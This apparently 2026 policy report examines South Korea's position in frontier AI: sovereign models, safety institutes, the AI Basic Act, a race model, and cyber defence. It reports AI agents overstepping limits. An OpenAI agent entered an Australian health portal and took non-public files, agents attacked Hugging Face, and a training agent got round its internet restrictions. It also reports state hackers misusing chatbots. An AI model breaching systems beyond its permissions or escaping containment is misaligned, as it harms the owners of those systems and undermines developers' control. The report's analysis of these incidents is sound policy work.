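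Choi Byoung-ho of Korea University wants the government to look beyond foundation models and support specialised AI that Korean companies can export, in fields such as manufacturing, defence and culture. Anton Leicht similarly advises importing the best models and limiting support for national champions. KISDI favours spending on models but warned that forcing people to use a Korean system cut off from the world market would lower efficiency and attract little demand. Korean AI chips would not bring full independence either, because programmers would still rely on American software to use them. Several countries could share the cost of a joint project, but it would then be harder to decide who controls the result.

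Ryu admitted that companies eliminated from the contest carried a stigma and that the ministry had known of this risk in advance. The frontier programme will need capable engineers like those at Naver and Motif. Opening the tender to any company should help if the eliminated firms believe that the ministry will judge them afresh.

The government is most likely to waste the money if it keeps funding a model that is worse than one it could download for free. It could reduce that risk by publishing each Korean model's score on release day alongside those of the best American, Chinese and other open-weight models, using tests that the developers have not seen. If the Korean frontier model can't beat the open models at work that Korean ministries and companies need, the 10,000 chips could run the open models instead, and the engineers could adapt them.

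## What say does South Korea have in AI safety standards?

South Korea helps write the tests for advanced AI, but no American developer has to take them. Its AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, gives the science ministry some legal power over the companies behind the largest models. The ministry has suspended penalties until at least January 2027, and the largest fine it could then impose is about $20,000.

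### The Seoul summit

South Korea and Britain hosted the second international AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, six months after the first at Bletchley Park in England. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, as well as Samsung, Naver and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

Each company promised to decide what level of severe risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risk below that level. It also promised to publish its method before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Naver published its method within weeks, and most of the leading American developers have published theirs.

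The commitments are voluntary, and companies face no penalty for breaking them. Each company sets its own threshold and judges whether a model has crossed it, so a signatory can keep its promise and still take risks that the South Korean government would reject. For GPT-6 Astra, for example, OpenAI defined the "Critical" level, ran the tests and decided which functions to hold back.

### The Korean institute and its network

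At the same summit, ten countries and the European Union agreed to link their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models. South Korea opened its own in November 2024 inside a state electronics research centre near Seoul and planned to hire about 30 staff. That month the institutes of ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and South Korea, formed an international network.

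The network has run three joint exercises, mainly to find out how to test models reliably.

| Exercise | What the institutes tested | Who led |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1, on academic knowledge, invented answers and several languages | United States, Britain, Singapore |
| Early 2025 | Two open-weight models in ten languages, including Korean, with more than 6,000 translated prompts | Singapore |
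| Mid-2025 | AI agents, on leaking sensitive information, fraud and hacking | Singapore, Britain |

The second exercise gives the best reason to have a Korean institute. Models' safeguards were stronger in some languages than in others, and automated graders were sometimes less reliable than people. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English may therefore comply in Korean, and an American lab with few Korean speakers could miss this.

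American enthusiasm faded after the first exercise, and the participants listed for the second and third did not include the American institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and told it to focus on voluntary standards and on national security risks such as hacking and biological weapons. The department also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". In December 2025 the network dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

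The network has survived, but important testing also happens outside it. The British and American institutes assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 together in July 2026, without the other members.

### The June 2026 agreement with OpenAI

The Korean institute signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI in June 2026, days after Washington cut off foreign access to Anthropic's best models. OpenAI already had agreements with the American, British and Japanese institutes. According to *South Korea Joins OpenAI's AI Security Alliance as 4th Nation* (IANS, 2026), the two sides will prepare a global framework for evaluating AI security and exchange technical information to develop tests that reflect Korean language and society.

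The terms the science ministry announced do not include access to models before release. The two sides still had to hold a working meeting on the details, so they could add it there. For now, OpenAI has promised help with building tests, but the institute may have to wait until a model is released to run them.

The American institute has had a stronger arrangement since August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it major new models before and after release. Britain's institute has also tested models before launch, including Astra. Neither country obtained this access through a law that compels developers. Schwab and colleagues note that the British institute tests only models that companies choose to submit. In September, the White House briefly asked developers to keep new models from the British, which shows that even a well-established arrangement offers little protection.

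South Korea also lacks the British institute's staff and testing record, which give developers a practical reason to share models early. KISA, the internet security agency, has access to OpenAI's restricted cyber models, but only as a customer. The Korean institute would need a different kind of access, including to versions with the safeguards switched off, to find out how dangerous the models are.

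### What the AI Basic Act requires

Parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. Mok (2026), in *South Korea May Regret Being First with New AI Law*, suggests that hosting the summit made local politicians want to be at the forefront. The act took effect on 22 January 2026 and places duties on companies in three areas.

| Area | What it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI | Services that produce text, images, sound or video | Tell users that they are dealing with AI; label the output, visibly or audibly if people could mistake it for real |
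| High-impact AI | Systems that could seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in listed fields such as health care, energy, hiring and lending | Manage risks, explain results, protect users and provide human supervision |
| High-performance AI | Models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that also meet two other conditions | Manage risks throughout the model's life and send the ministry a safety report |

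The second row matters to the bank in Seoul because lending is on the list. In January Kim Kyeong-man, the ministry's head of AI policy, said that the duties do not apply where a person makes the final decision, ZDNet Korea reported. On that reading, the bank's loan summaries are exempt. But Lee Geun-woo, a lawyer at the Korean firm Hwawoo, warns in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름* (2026) that a human signature may not be enough if staff simply accept the AI's ranking of applicants. A summary that leaves out a missed payment could decide a loan as much as a score would.

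Lee advises companies to keep written reasons for concluding that a system is not high-impact, and to include in their contracts a right to obtain the developer's assessment. The bank may struggle to get that right from OpenAI or Anthropic. It can also ask the ministry for a ruling, which Mok says takes 30 days and sometimes 60.

Foreign companies must name a local representative to deal with the regulator if they have worldwide revenue of 1 trillion won ($680 million), Korean revenue of 10 billion won, or an average of more than a million daily users in South Korea (Cho, 2026, *Could you be fined for AI content?*). Officials expect the rule to apply to only a handful of firms, such as Google and OpenAI. Anthropic should be among them, since Korean card payments to it came to about 27 billion won in February 2026 alone.

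The ministry can contact a company through its representative, but it can impose only small penalties. It must first order the company to correct a breach, and can fine it up to 30 million won ($20,300) only if the company ignores the order, according to The Korea Herald's *Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. In February, Koreans spent the equivalent of that maximum fine on AI services by card roughly every 13 minutes. The European Union can fine the developer of a general-purpose model 3% of its worldwide turnover.

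The ministry will in principle not investigate or fine anyone during a grace period of at least a year, which it may extend. Lee points out that companies must already meet the duties, because only the sanctions are on hold. Many have trouble working out what the duties are. By late September, companies had sent the ministry's support desk 461 online enquiries, 212 of them about the labelling and disclosure rules, Electronic Times reported. In November, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at another Korean firm, criticised the act for leaving unclear who is responsible when an AI agent acts by itself and causes harm, according to ZDNet Korea.

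The ministry is rewriting its guidelines on high-impact AI and aims to finish in January 2027, when the minimum grace period ends. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told Seoul Shinmun (2026) that South Korea needed responsible development but must not slow down.

### Does any American model fall under the act?

In January 2026, Kim told reporters on the ministry's behalf that no model in South Korea or abroad met the criteria for high-performance AI, and described the duty as a precaution for future models.

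On computing power alone, that was doubtful even then, because Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, released in July 2025, used five times the threshold. But a model must also be state of the art and pose a severe enough risk, and the ministry may have thought that no model posed that much risk. Developers rarely publish how much compute they use, so the ministry would also have had to rely on outside estimates or ask the companies.

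The January answer is harder to defend now that OpenAI rates Astra's hacking ability as "Critical" and the US government has considered Anthropic's Mythos 5 dangerous enough to withhold from all foreigners. Seoul would have trouble arguing that neither model poses a severe risk. Schwab and colleagues report that in the summer the ministry was consulting on a draft notice for operators above the compute threshold. The final version could settle the question.

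Some in the Korean industry object to the threshold because a model that took a lot of computing power to train isn't necessarily dangerous. According to ZDNet Korea, the ministry replied that computing power is one way of anticipating risk and not an absolute standard. An equally serious problem is that a smaller model trained for hacking could do more harm than a large general one and still escape the duty.

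The ministry may find the rule easiest to apply to a Korean model. The 10,000-chip cluster planned for 2027 would pass 10²⁶ operations in about three weeks. If a model trained there met the other two conditions, officials could visit its developer, inspect its records and, as shareholders, ask for more than the act requires.

### Trade pressure and Seoul's defence

American trade complaints against South Korea have mostly concerned digital rules other than the AI Basic Act, such as limits on exporting map data and proposals to regulate online platforms. However, Washington's demands are broad enough to cover the act too. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules discriminate against American companies. In the trade deal that November, Seoul promised that its laws on digital services would not discriminate against American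 companies or create unnecessary barriers for them.

American officials could argue that two parts of the act break that promise. Only foreign companies have to name a local representative, and the compute threshold is so high that it applies mainly to American models. Seoul has a good answer to the first objection, because Korean companies already have offices that the ministry can contact. It can defend the threshold by saying that the same number applies to everyone and that a lower one would burden smaller developers.

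So far Korean officials have defended the act mainly by stressing how little it demands. Kim said that it starts from "the most basic level of global consensus" and that more than 80% of its provisions promote the industry. Amazon's cloud business called South Korea's first year of guidance without punishment a useful reference for other countries, as 심 (2026) reported in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*. Amazon sells cloud services to Korean customers, so it has a commercial reason to praise a law that isn't being enforced. It also complains that differing national rules discourage investment, and would prefer international standards.

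Korean start-ups have been less happy. Mok cites a survey in which 98% of 101 local AI start-ups had no system for complying with the act. The head of the association that ran the survey asked why South Korea had to be first.

### How South Korea compares with other middle powers

The most systematic comparison is by Schwab and colleagues, who searched the official sources of twenty jurisdictions in June and July 2026 for rules on assessing severe risks, testing models, banning dangerous uses, and reporting serious incidents. They found 382 provisions in 101 legal and policy texts. In 205 cases, a complete search for one of these subjects in one jurisdiction found nothing.

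Only 22% of the provisions are binding, and ten of the twenty jurisdictions have no binding provisions. South Korea has eight binding provisions, and it is the only country in the study to have written its own binding rules that define large models, set a compute threshold, and impose duties on the companies responsible.

| Jurisdiction | Binding provisions | Compute level that triggers duties | Testing body can act on its findings | Binding duty on developers to report serious incidents |
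|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 26 | 10²⁵ operations | Yes | Yes |
| Britain | 12, all in laws on particular sectors | None | No | No |
| South Korea | 8 | 10²⁶ operations, with two other conditions | No | No |
| Japan | 0 | None | No | No |

The last two columns matter most for South Korea. If its institute discovered that a model helps users plan an attack on a power station, it would have no authority to order a change. South Korea's one provision on reporting incidents is in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. Under these guidelines, a bank should tell its supervisor immediately if its American model fails in a way that threatens the financial system. They include no deadline in hours or days, no penalty and no expectations of the developer.

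The study's findings on South Korea are less certain than its neat figures suggest. Nobody on the team read Korean well enough to work without AI translation, although an outside expert checked the results. The paper is also inconsistent about Article 30 of the act. Its abstract states that no jurisdiction outside the EU requires developers to have models evaluated, but its detailed findings count Article 30 as such a requirement. The abstract is closer to the truth, because Article 30 only tells companies that provide high-impact AI to make an effort to obtain certification. Some news reports, including CoinGeek's *South Korea's AI Act comes into force with safety measures* (2026), wrongly describe certification as compulsory.

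The researchers recorded what the rules require but not whether anyone follows them. A Japanese expert told them that companies there understand ministry guidance to mean "obey", so Japan's zero understates its government's influence. The study's criteria also come partly from the EU's AI Act, which helps explain why the EU scores best.

### Could South Korea certify models for both great powers?

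*Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that countries between the United States and China could gain influence by vouching for AI systems that neither side trusts the other to check. It calls these countries "technological swing states" and uses South Korea, Singapore and India as examples.

Tran notes that even developers can't fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer. Methods that explain an answer afterwards often give a plausible story that doesn't reflect the model's actual workings, and different methods can contradict each other. Regulators therefore have to rely on procedures such as audits, certificates and incident reports. They already do this with medicines, which they may approve based on clinical trials before anyone fully understands how a drug works. Tran argues that because Washington and Beijing can't verify each other's claims about AI, a capable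 country with ties to both can run procedures that each finds credible.

Drug companies hand over their trial results because a regulator can keep the drug off the market. The Korean institute has no such power over AI models, and it often can't get a new American model before release.

Tran's evidence about certification comes from Singapore, whose voluntary AI governance framework several industry groups have adopted. The South Korean case instead concerns the waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep sending American equipment to their factories in China. Tran treats these waivers, and South Korea's place in the top tier of the 2025 chip rule, as gains from delaying a choice between the United States and China. Both depended on Washington's goodwill, and by the end of August 2025 Washington had abandoned the rule and then withdrawn the waivers. Tran acknowledges that the position is fragile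 and doesn't claim that the three governments planned their influence this way.

South Korea would also have to persuade both powers that it is neutral. It is an American military ally, belongs to Pax Silica and signed the San Francisco Declaration on protecting sensitive technology. Beijing is unlikely to accept Seoul's judgment on anything related to security. Washington had SK Telecom removed from Anthropic's security project over suspected links to China.

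The Korean institute could certify Chinese models more thoroughly than American ones. It can download Kimi K3, remove its safeguards and test it for as long as it likes without asking the developer. With a hosted American model, it sees only what the company's servers return. If the company changed the model after the test, the certificate would no longer apply to the version on sale.

A narrower version of Tran's idea looks workable. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that some Chinese developers want to look responsible to foreign buyers. The Korean institute could test how safely American and Chinese models behave in Korean, publish the results, and update them with each new version. Its methods would have to be repeatable by outsiders, but it wouldn't have to be neutral in the US-China rivalry. A Korean hospital choosing between two models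 could use the results regardless of what Beijing or Washington thought of them.

### What a country can require of models it does not make

A government that hosts no frontier developer can't control how a company trains a model. It can set conditions for selling the model in its territory, but the developer may decide that the market isn't worth the trouble. For example, in 2009 Google disabled uploads and comments on YouTube's Korean site rather than comply with a South Korean rule requiring large websites to check users' real names. Many Koreans got around this by changing the country setting in their accounts, while Korean websites still had to check identities. The Constitutional Court struck the rule down in 2012, and Mok lists it among the laws South Korea regretted.

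South Korea's government has more control over Korean buyers of AI than over American sellers. Japan uses its control over buyers in its 2026 guideline on government purchases of generative AI, which requires suppliers to show that a system passes certain checks before release and again after a major update to the model. South Korean ministries could write the same conditions into their contracts. Checks after updates are especially valuable for hosted models.

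Financial supervisors have similar influence over the bank in Seoul, which needs their approval to operate. They could make the voluntary reporting guideline mandatory, with a deadline, and require banks to get an incident-reporting clause from their AI suppliers. If every Korean bank needed that clause, OpenAI and Anthropic would find it easier to offer it to all of them than to negotiate with each one.

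Documents are the easiest thing for South Korea to demand from developers. Schwab and colleagues describe an argument that AI rules spread less readily than Europe's privacy rules did, because a company can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller paperwork only for Europe. That weakens any South Korean attempt to change the model itself, but developers can easily share the paperwork. Any model above South Korea's threshold is well above the EU's, so a developer that sells it in Europe should already have assessed its severe risks for EU regulators. The science ministry could accept the same assessment, in English, as the safety report that the AI Basic Act requires. American companies would then find it hard to call the Korean rule an extra burden, and the Korean institute would know which dangers the developer had looked for and which the institute still needed to test.

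## What does a hurried race cost countries that have no say in it?

The race exposes outside countries to accidents that they can't prevent, may not notice and have few legal means of punishing. In 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government health portal, and Canberra didn't hear about it for almost three months. An older theory helps explain why firms might take such risks with other people's systems.

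### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a capability *c* between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the risk to everyone depends on the winner's precautions.

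A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* measures enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large μ means that skill matters much more than corner-cutting.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. All of them choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε:

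- its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and since winning is worth *se* more than losing to a rival, it gains εse/μ;
- its AI becomes more dangerous in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it ε/n.

Teams keep cutting safety until the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong ones are careful. If all teams know each other's capabilities, the leader needs to worry only about the runner-up, and its safety equals its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

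| What the teams know | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Their own capability | 1 − nμ/((n+1)k) if μ < k; otherwise kⁿ/((n+1)μⁿ), where k = en − e + 1 |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − μ/(e(n+1)) if μ < e; otherwise 1 − μ/(e(n+1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n+1)μⁿ) |

With e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give these risks:

| Teams | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
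|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity makes the race safer. With three teams, halving *e* cuts the risks in the middle row to 0%, 25% and 32%. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. For example, at *e* = 0.5 and μ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because a larger field is less likely to produce a weak winner.

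A third American supplier gives the bank in Seoul lower prices and a spare model, but in the table a third team adds 11 to 33 points of risk. The result on information is also unwelcome for allies, because AI companies compete on public leaderboards, which puts them closest to the table's last column.

### The country outside the race

The model doesn't include countries without a team. Suppose South Korea joins it as a bystander that suffers in a disaster and benefits equally whichever team succeeds. Its enmity is zero, so it would always choose complete safety. But each team weighs only its own gains and losses, so adding any number of bystanders leaves every figure in the table unchanged.

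Australia is a clearer example than South Korea of a country with no say in the race. South Korea sells memory chips to most of the competing firms, and a faster race increases its orders, so it gains something whichever firm leads.

The model also has a single finish line, whereas the lead in the 2026 race has changed hands often. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a leaked 2023 Google memo which said that no laboratory had a "moat", a lasting advantage that rivals can't overcome. Without a lasting advantage, any one win is less valuable, which should encourage caution, but the firms also run the risk again with every new AI model.

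In the model, only the winner can cause harm, and the harm ruins the winner too. But a laboratory in third place can also have an accident, and an AI system can cause one before it is released. If the damage falls on a foreign government and the developer loses little, the developer has less reason to be careful than the model assumes.

However, precautions don't always slow a team down. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one contributor pointed out that an AI needs some safety to be useful at all. The discussion also includes a suggestion to add a government regulator, which the original model lacks.

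### An OpenAI agent in an Australian government portal

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It was an internal version without the usual safeguards of a public model. After failing to get non-public data from a national health institute, it obtained non-public files from a portal where researchers look up statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI says it found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

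Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents that the government gave parliament on 23 November to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. It began the review after its agents attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face in July. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the message the next afternoon, confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach on 19 September.

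That was 92 days after the breach. OpenAI did not notice the breach for up to 54 of those days, then kept it to itself for at least 29. The news took the last nine days to pass through the Australian government. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a software-assisted digest, adds that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met OpenAI's Sam Altman about a week before the email arrived.

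The documents also show that on 18 September a minister's staff worried OpenAI would publish news of the breach first, and that the agency's security chief planned to ask the company to say nothing without mutual agreement. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed the breach in New York on 23 September. He said Australia had expressed "extreme concern" to Altman, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

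A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to attend and sent his chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Kwon said OpenAI had waited because it wanted more facts. He also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had taken data, some of it non-public, from at least five federal and state websites. In September Marles had described the agents' activity on three sites other than the Medicare portal as entirely normal.

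An ally can't easily check such statements. Only OpenAI has the records, and it was using about 7,000 chips, at more than $500,000 a day, to search them for similar incidents. South Korea lends its three foundation model teams fewer than half that many chips in total.

### What the law offered Australia

Australia had no clear legal remedy. Albanese first said an inquiry would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reported that by November the federal police had received no formal report of a crime and had opened no investigation, and that it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law.

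Australia's main offence of unauthorised access to data is difficult to apply here because it requires a person to intend the access and to know that it is unauthorised. A court can attribute intent to a company through its senior managers or its corporate culture, but OpenAI says that the breach was an accident and that the company learned of it two months later. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said that nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Privacy law was little help either, because Australia's duty to report data breaches covers only personal information that an organisation itself holds.

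OpenAI therefore had no evident duty to tell the Australian government anything. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the committee that notification was at their discretion, and both said they would welcome a legal duty to notify, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In a survey described in Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025), 80% of experts had already rated the government's measures against unauthorised actions by AI agents as inadequate.

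On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports plans for a regulator that could fine companies for poor security, for refusing independent checks of their models or for failing to report incidents quickly. A bill is due in 2027. Albanese presented mandatory reporting as settled, but the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only to "consider" it. A new offence of failing to prevent an AI model from doing harm is also only under consideration. The government has not published the review, and Albanese suggested national security was the reason.

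The planned standards would apply to frontier companies that want to operate in Australia. They would cover OpenAI because it wants Australian customers. But its agent got into the portal over the internet during the company's own testing, so a foreign laboratory with no business in Australia could cause the same accident and have little to fear from the regulator.

Some Australian agencies want developers to train models in Australia, which they say would give the government "access and influence". Training there would also put some training runs under Australian jurisdiction. OpenAI and Anthropic say Australia would have to change its copyright law first, but the government has refused them an exemption.

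### Could it happen in South Korea?

Incidents involving OpenAI's agents may already have affected Korean organisations. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of such incidents, but the figure came without a list of countries, so it is unclear whether any of them is Korean.

South Korea would face much the same legal problem as Australia. Korean law requires online service providers to report intrusions into their own systems, but only within 24 hours of discovering them. The AI Basic Act doesn't require the developer whose agent broke in to report the intrusion, but Korean officials could insist that OpenAI at least contact them through its local representative instead of a public inbox.

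### The moves to slow down

After AI lab employees called for a slower pace in a July letter, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside the labs, coordinating pace across companies, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for its rivals, and Altman promised to match that commitment, the news agency ANI reported.

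Evaluators working inside a laboratory could protect allies better than pre-release tests do, because accidents such as the Medicare breach can happen during internal runs. Evaluators with access to the records of those runs might have found the breach sooner. Allies would benefit fully only if the evaluators were allowed to warn foreign governments.

In August OpenAI also began a two-week pause in the training that prepares models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In late September it paused all tool-based training, testing and other use of its most capable models, the Associated Press reported. Press accounts gave different triggers for this pause, including an agent in training getting round its internet restrictions on 20 September and agents probing American government websites. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1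 Astra, which it had planned to release in October.

These pauses did not slow the race for long, since OpenAI had released a new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, by the end of November.

Governments made two agreements in the same weeks, and no ally was a party to either. On 25 September, after a summit between President Trump and President Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel with Beijing for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. The Americans call the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry, Beijing should now be able to raise it directly with Washington, whereas Australia, a treaty ally, had just learned of a breach from an email to a public inbox.

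On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor who made sure a company kept its AI agents contained would protect Australia as well as the United States. But the accord is voluntary and creates no legal duties, so Australia couldn't use it to demand an auditor's findings.

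Some US allies had seats on the UN Security Council when Altman and Amodei briefed it on 23 September. Britain and France are permanent members, but South Korea's two-year term had ended in 2025. The briefing settled nothing about the pace of development.

Only Washington and Moscow negotiated the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, but the United States consulted NATO governments throughout the talks in a standing committee, the Special Consultative Group. Seoul and Canberra could ask for a similar arrangement alongside the US–China dialogue.

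### Would a slower American pace help allies?

The argument for slowing down is that allies need time. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest the immediate problem may be that AI finds software weaknesses faster than organisations can fix them. Each month that attackers go without a better tool gives a Korean hospital with a few technicians more time to fix its software.

Those who want to keep the pace up reply that attackers won't wait. Australia's electronic intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, up 80%, and said that hackers linked to China, Russia and North Korea were targeting Australia and its allies, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). If American developers slowed down alone, allied defenders would be stuck with older models while Chinese models caught up, and South Korea would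 sell less memory. In July, when campaigners wanted a moratorium on new data centres, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that no government could "press pause", the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research body, reported.

The race model shows what the disagreement depends on. If the teams are the United States and China, with e = 1 and μ = 1, and neither knows its capability, both choose a safety level of s = 0.5. If the United States alone raises its safety level to 0.7, its chance of winning falls from 50% to (1 − 0.2)²/2, or 32%.

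| Safety levels | Disaster | American AI that works | Chinese AI that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at 0.5 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| America 0.7, China 0.5 | 43.6% | 22.4% | 34% |
| Both at 0.7 | 30% | 35% | 35% |

In an example with invented numbers, if America slows down alone, South Korea gives up 2.6 points of American success for 9 points of Chinese success. That is a good trade only if South Korea would find a Chinese success at least 29% as good as an American one (2.6 ÷ 9), and reasonable Koreans would disagree about whether it is. If both countries slow down, South Korea is better off whatever it thinks of China, so it has more to gain from the US–China dialogue than from another pause at OpenAI.

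Some protection doesn't require a slower race. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much of the near-term risk comes from how developers contain and deploy their models, and that the Hugging Face attack was a failure of containment. The Medicare breach looks similar, and no public evidence shows that haste caused it. Kwon told the committee that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests. When another agent got into a New South Wales government system shortly before the hearing, OpenAI told the state within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*.

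## How does dependence on American AI affect South Korea's defence?

South Korea's cyber defenders already use American models and once lost access to some of them. Its armed forces run mostly Korean software, but in a war with North Korea they would fight beside Americans who use American AI to pick targets, and they would need much of what those systems produce. Under a planned change of command, a Korean general would direct the war with the help of systems that the United States owns, which makes this dependence more pressing.

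### Why defenders without strong models fall behind

Rebecca Slayton, a Cornell University scholar, argued in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that it is too simple to say, as people often do, that attackers have the advantage in cyberspace because they need only one way in while defenders must guard everything. She compares what a particular attacker and a particular defender each gain, minus what they spend. Their costs depend mostly on how skilfully they manage their technology. By her estimate, Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, very likely cost its makers much more than it cost Iran.

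On Slayton's account, AI helps whichever side's costs it cuts more. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) explains why that is often the attacker when the target is a "trailing-edge" organisation, one with old software and too few security staff. Many of these organisations have escaped so far because they weren't worth an expert's time. An attacker who wants money will go ahead if:

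chance of success × payoff > cost of the attempt

If a hypothetical rural Korean clinic would pay a $20,000 ransom and an attack has a 2% chance of working, the attempt is worth $400 on average. An attack that takes $5,000 of a skilled team's time would therefore lose money. But in March 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of one full AI attempt on a simulated company network at about £65, or roughly $90, as Woodward and Rogoyski report. At that price the clinic is worth attacking unless it cuts the chance of success below about 0.45% ($90 ÷ $20,000). Real attacks cost more, because the laboratory price leaves out the people who check the AI's work.

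Woodward and Rogoyski extend the argument to countries. A state is on the trailing edge if its enemies use strong models but its defenders can't, because of high prices, poor infrastructure or another government's export order. When KISA lost access to Mythos in June, North Korea had no official access to lose, and it can still download Chinese open-weight models, which American orders don't cover.

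Defenders have had successes with AI too. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw that only attackers knew about in SQLite, a widely used database engine, in time for it to be patched. A month later DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, finished a two-year contest between systems that find and patch flaws in real open-source software by themselves. IBM has found that organisations making heavy use of security AI save more than $2 million per breach, though they probably have better security in general. The British centre also found that AI attacks were still fairly easy to detect.

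Most of these gains go to organisations with good engineers. Samsung can probably benefit overall if it keeps its access, while the clinic depends on others to find its weaknesses and on its own technician to install the patches. The June cut-off probably did little lasting harm, since it was short and KISA still had a cybersecurity model from OpenAI. A year-long cut-off would be much worse, because attackers' tools would improve in the meantime.

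### What North Korea does with AI

Google has counted more than 57 state-backed hacking groups using AI, including North Korean ones, according to CSIS's *AI Security Strategy and South Korea's Challenges*. In its own January 2025 report, Google said North Koreans had used its Gemini model to research targets, get help with code and draft job applications. It concluded that AI was making hackers more productive without giving them new abilities.

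The job applications are part of a long-running fraud in which North Koreans pose as foreign programmers, work remotely for Western companies and send their pay to the regime. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that some of them were using Claude to get and keep jobs at large American companies, although they couldn't write code or professional English without it. The following month Genians, a South Korean security firm, reported that the North Korean group Kimsuky had used ChatGPT to help fake a South Korean military identity card for a phishing campaign.

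These reports cover only the users whom companies caught, and the models have improved a great deal since. They describe AI as an assistant, but it had a larger role in the 2025 campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state group. The model did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, while people made the main decisions and had to check its results, some of which it had invented. North Korea can do great damage without AI's help. The FBI blamed it for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025.

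AI's help with English is less useful to North Korean hackers when they attack South Korea, since they already speak Korean. They benefit more from the cheaper skilled labour AI provides, because North Korea is small and poor, has few trained hackers, and could use AI to attack many more South Korean targets at once. Park reported that when the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, announced the planned Korean security model in July, he said AI could find vulnerabilities and exploit them "with ease".

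### Maven, the American targeting system

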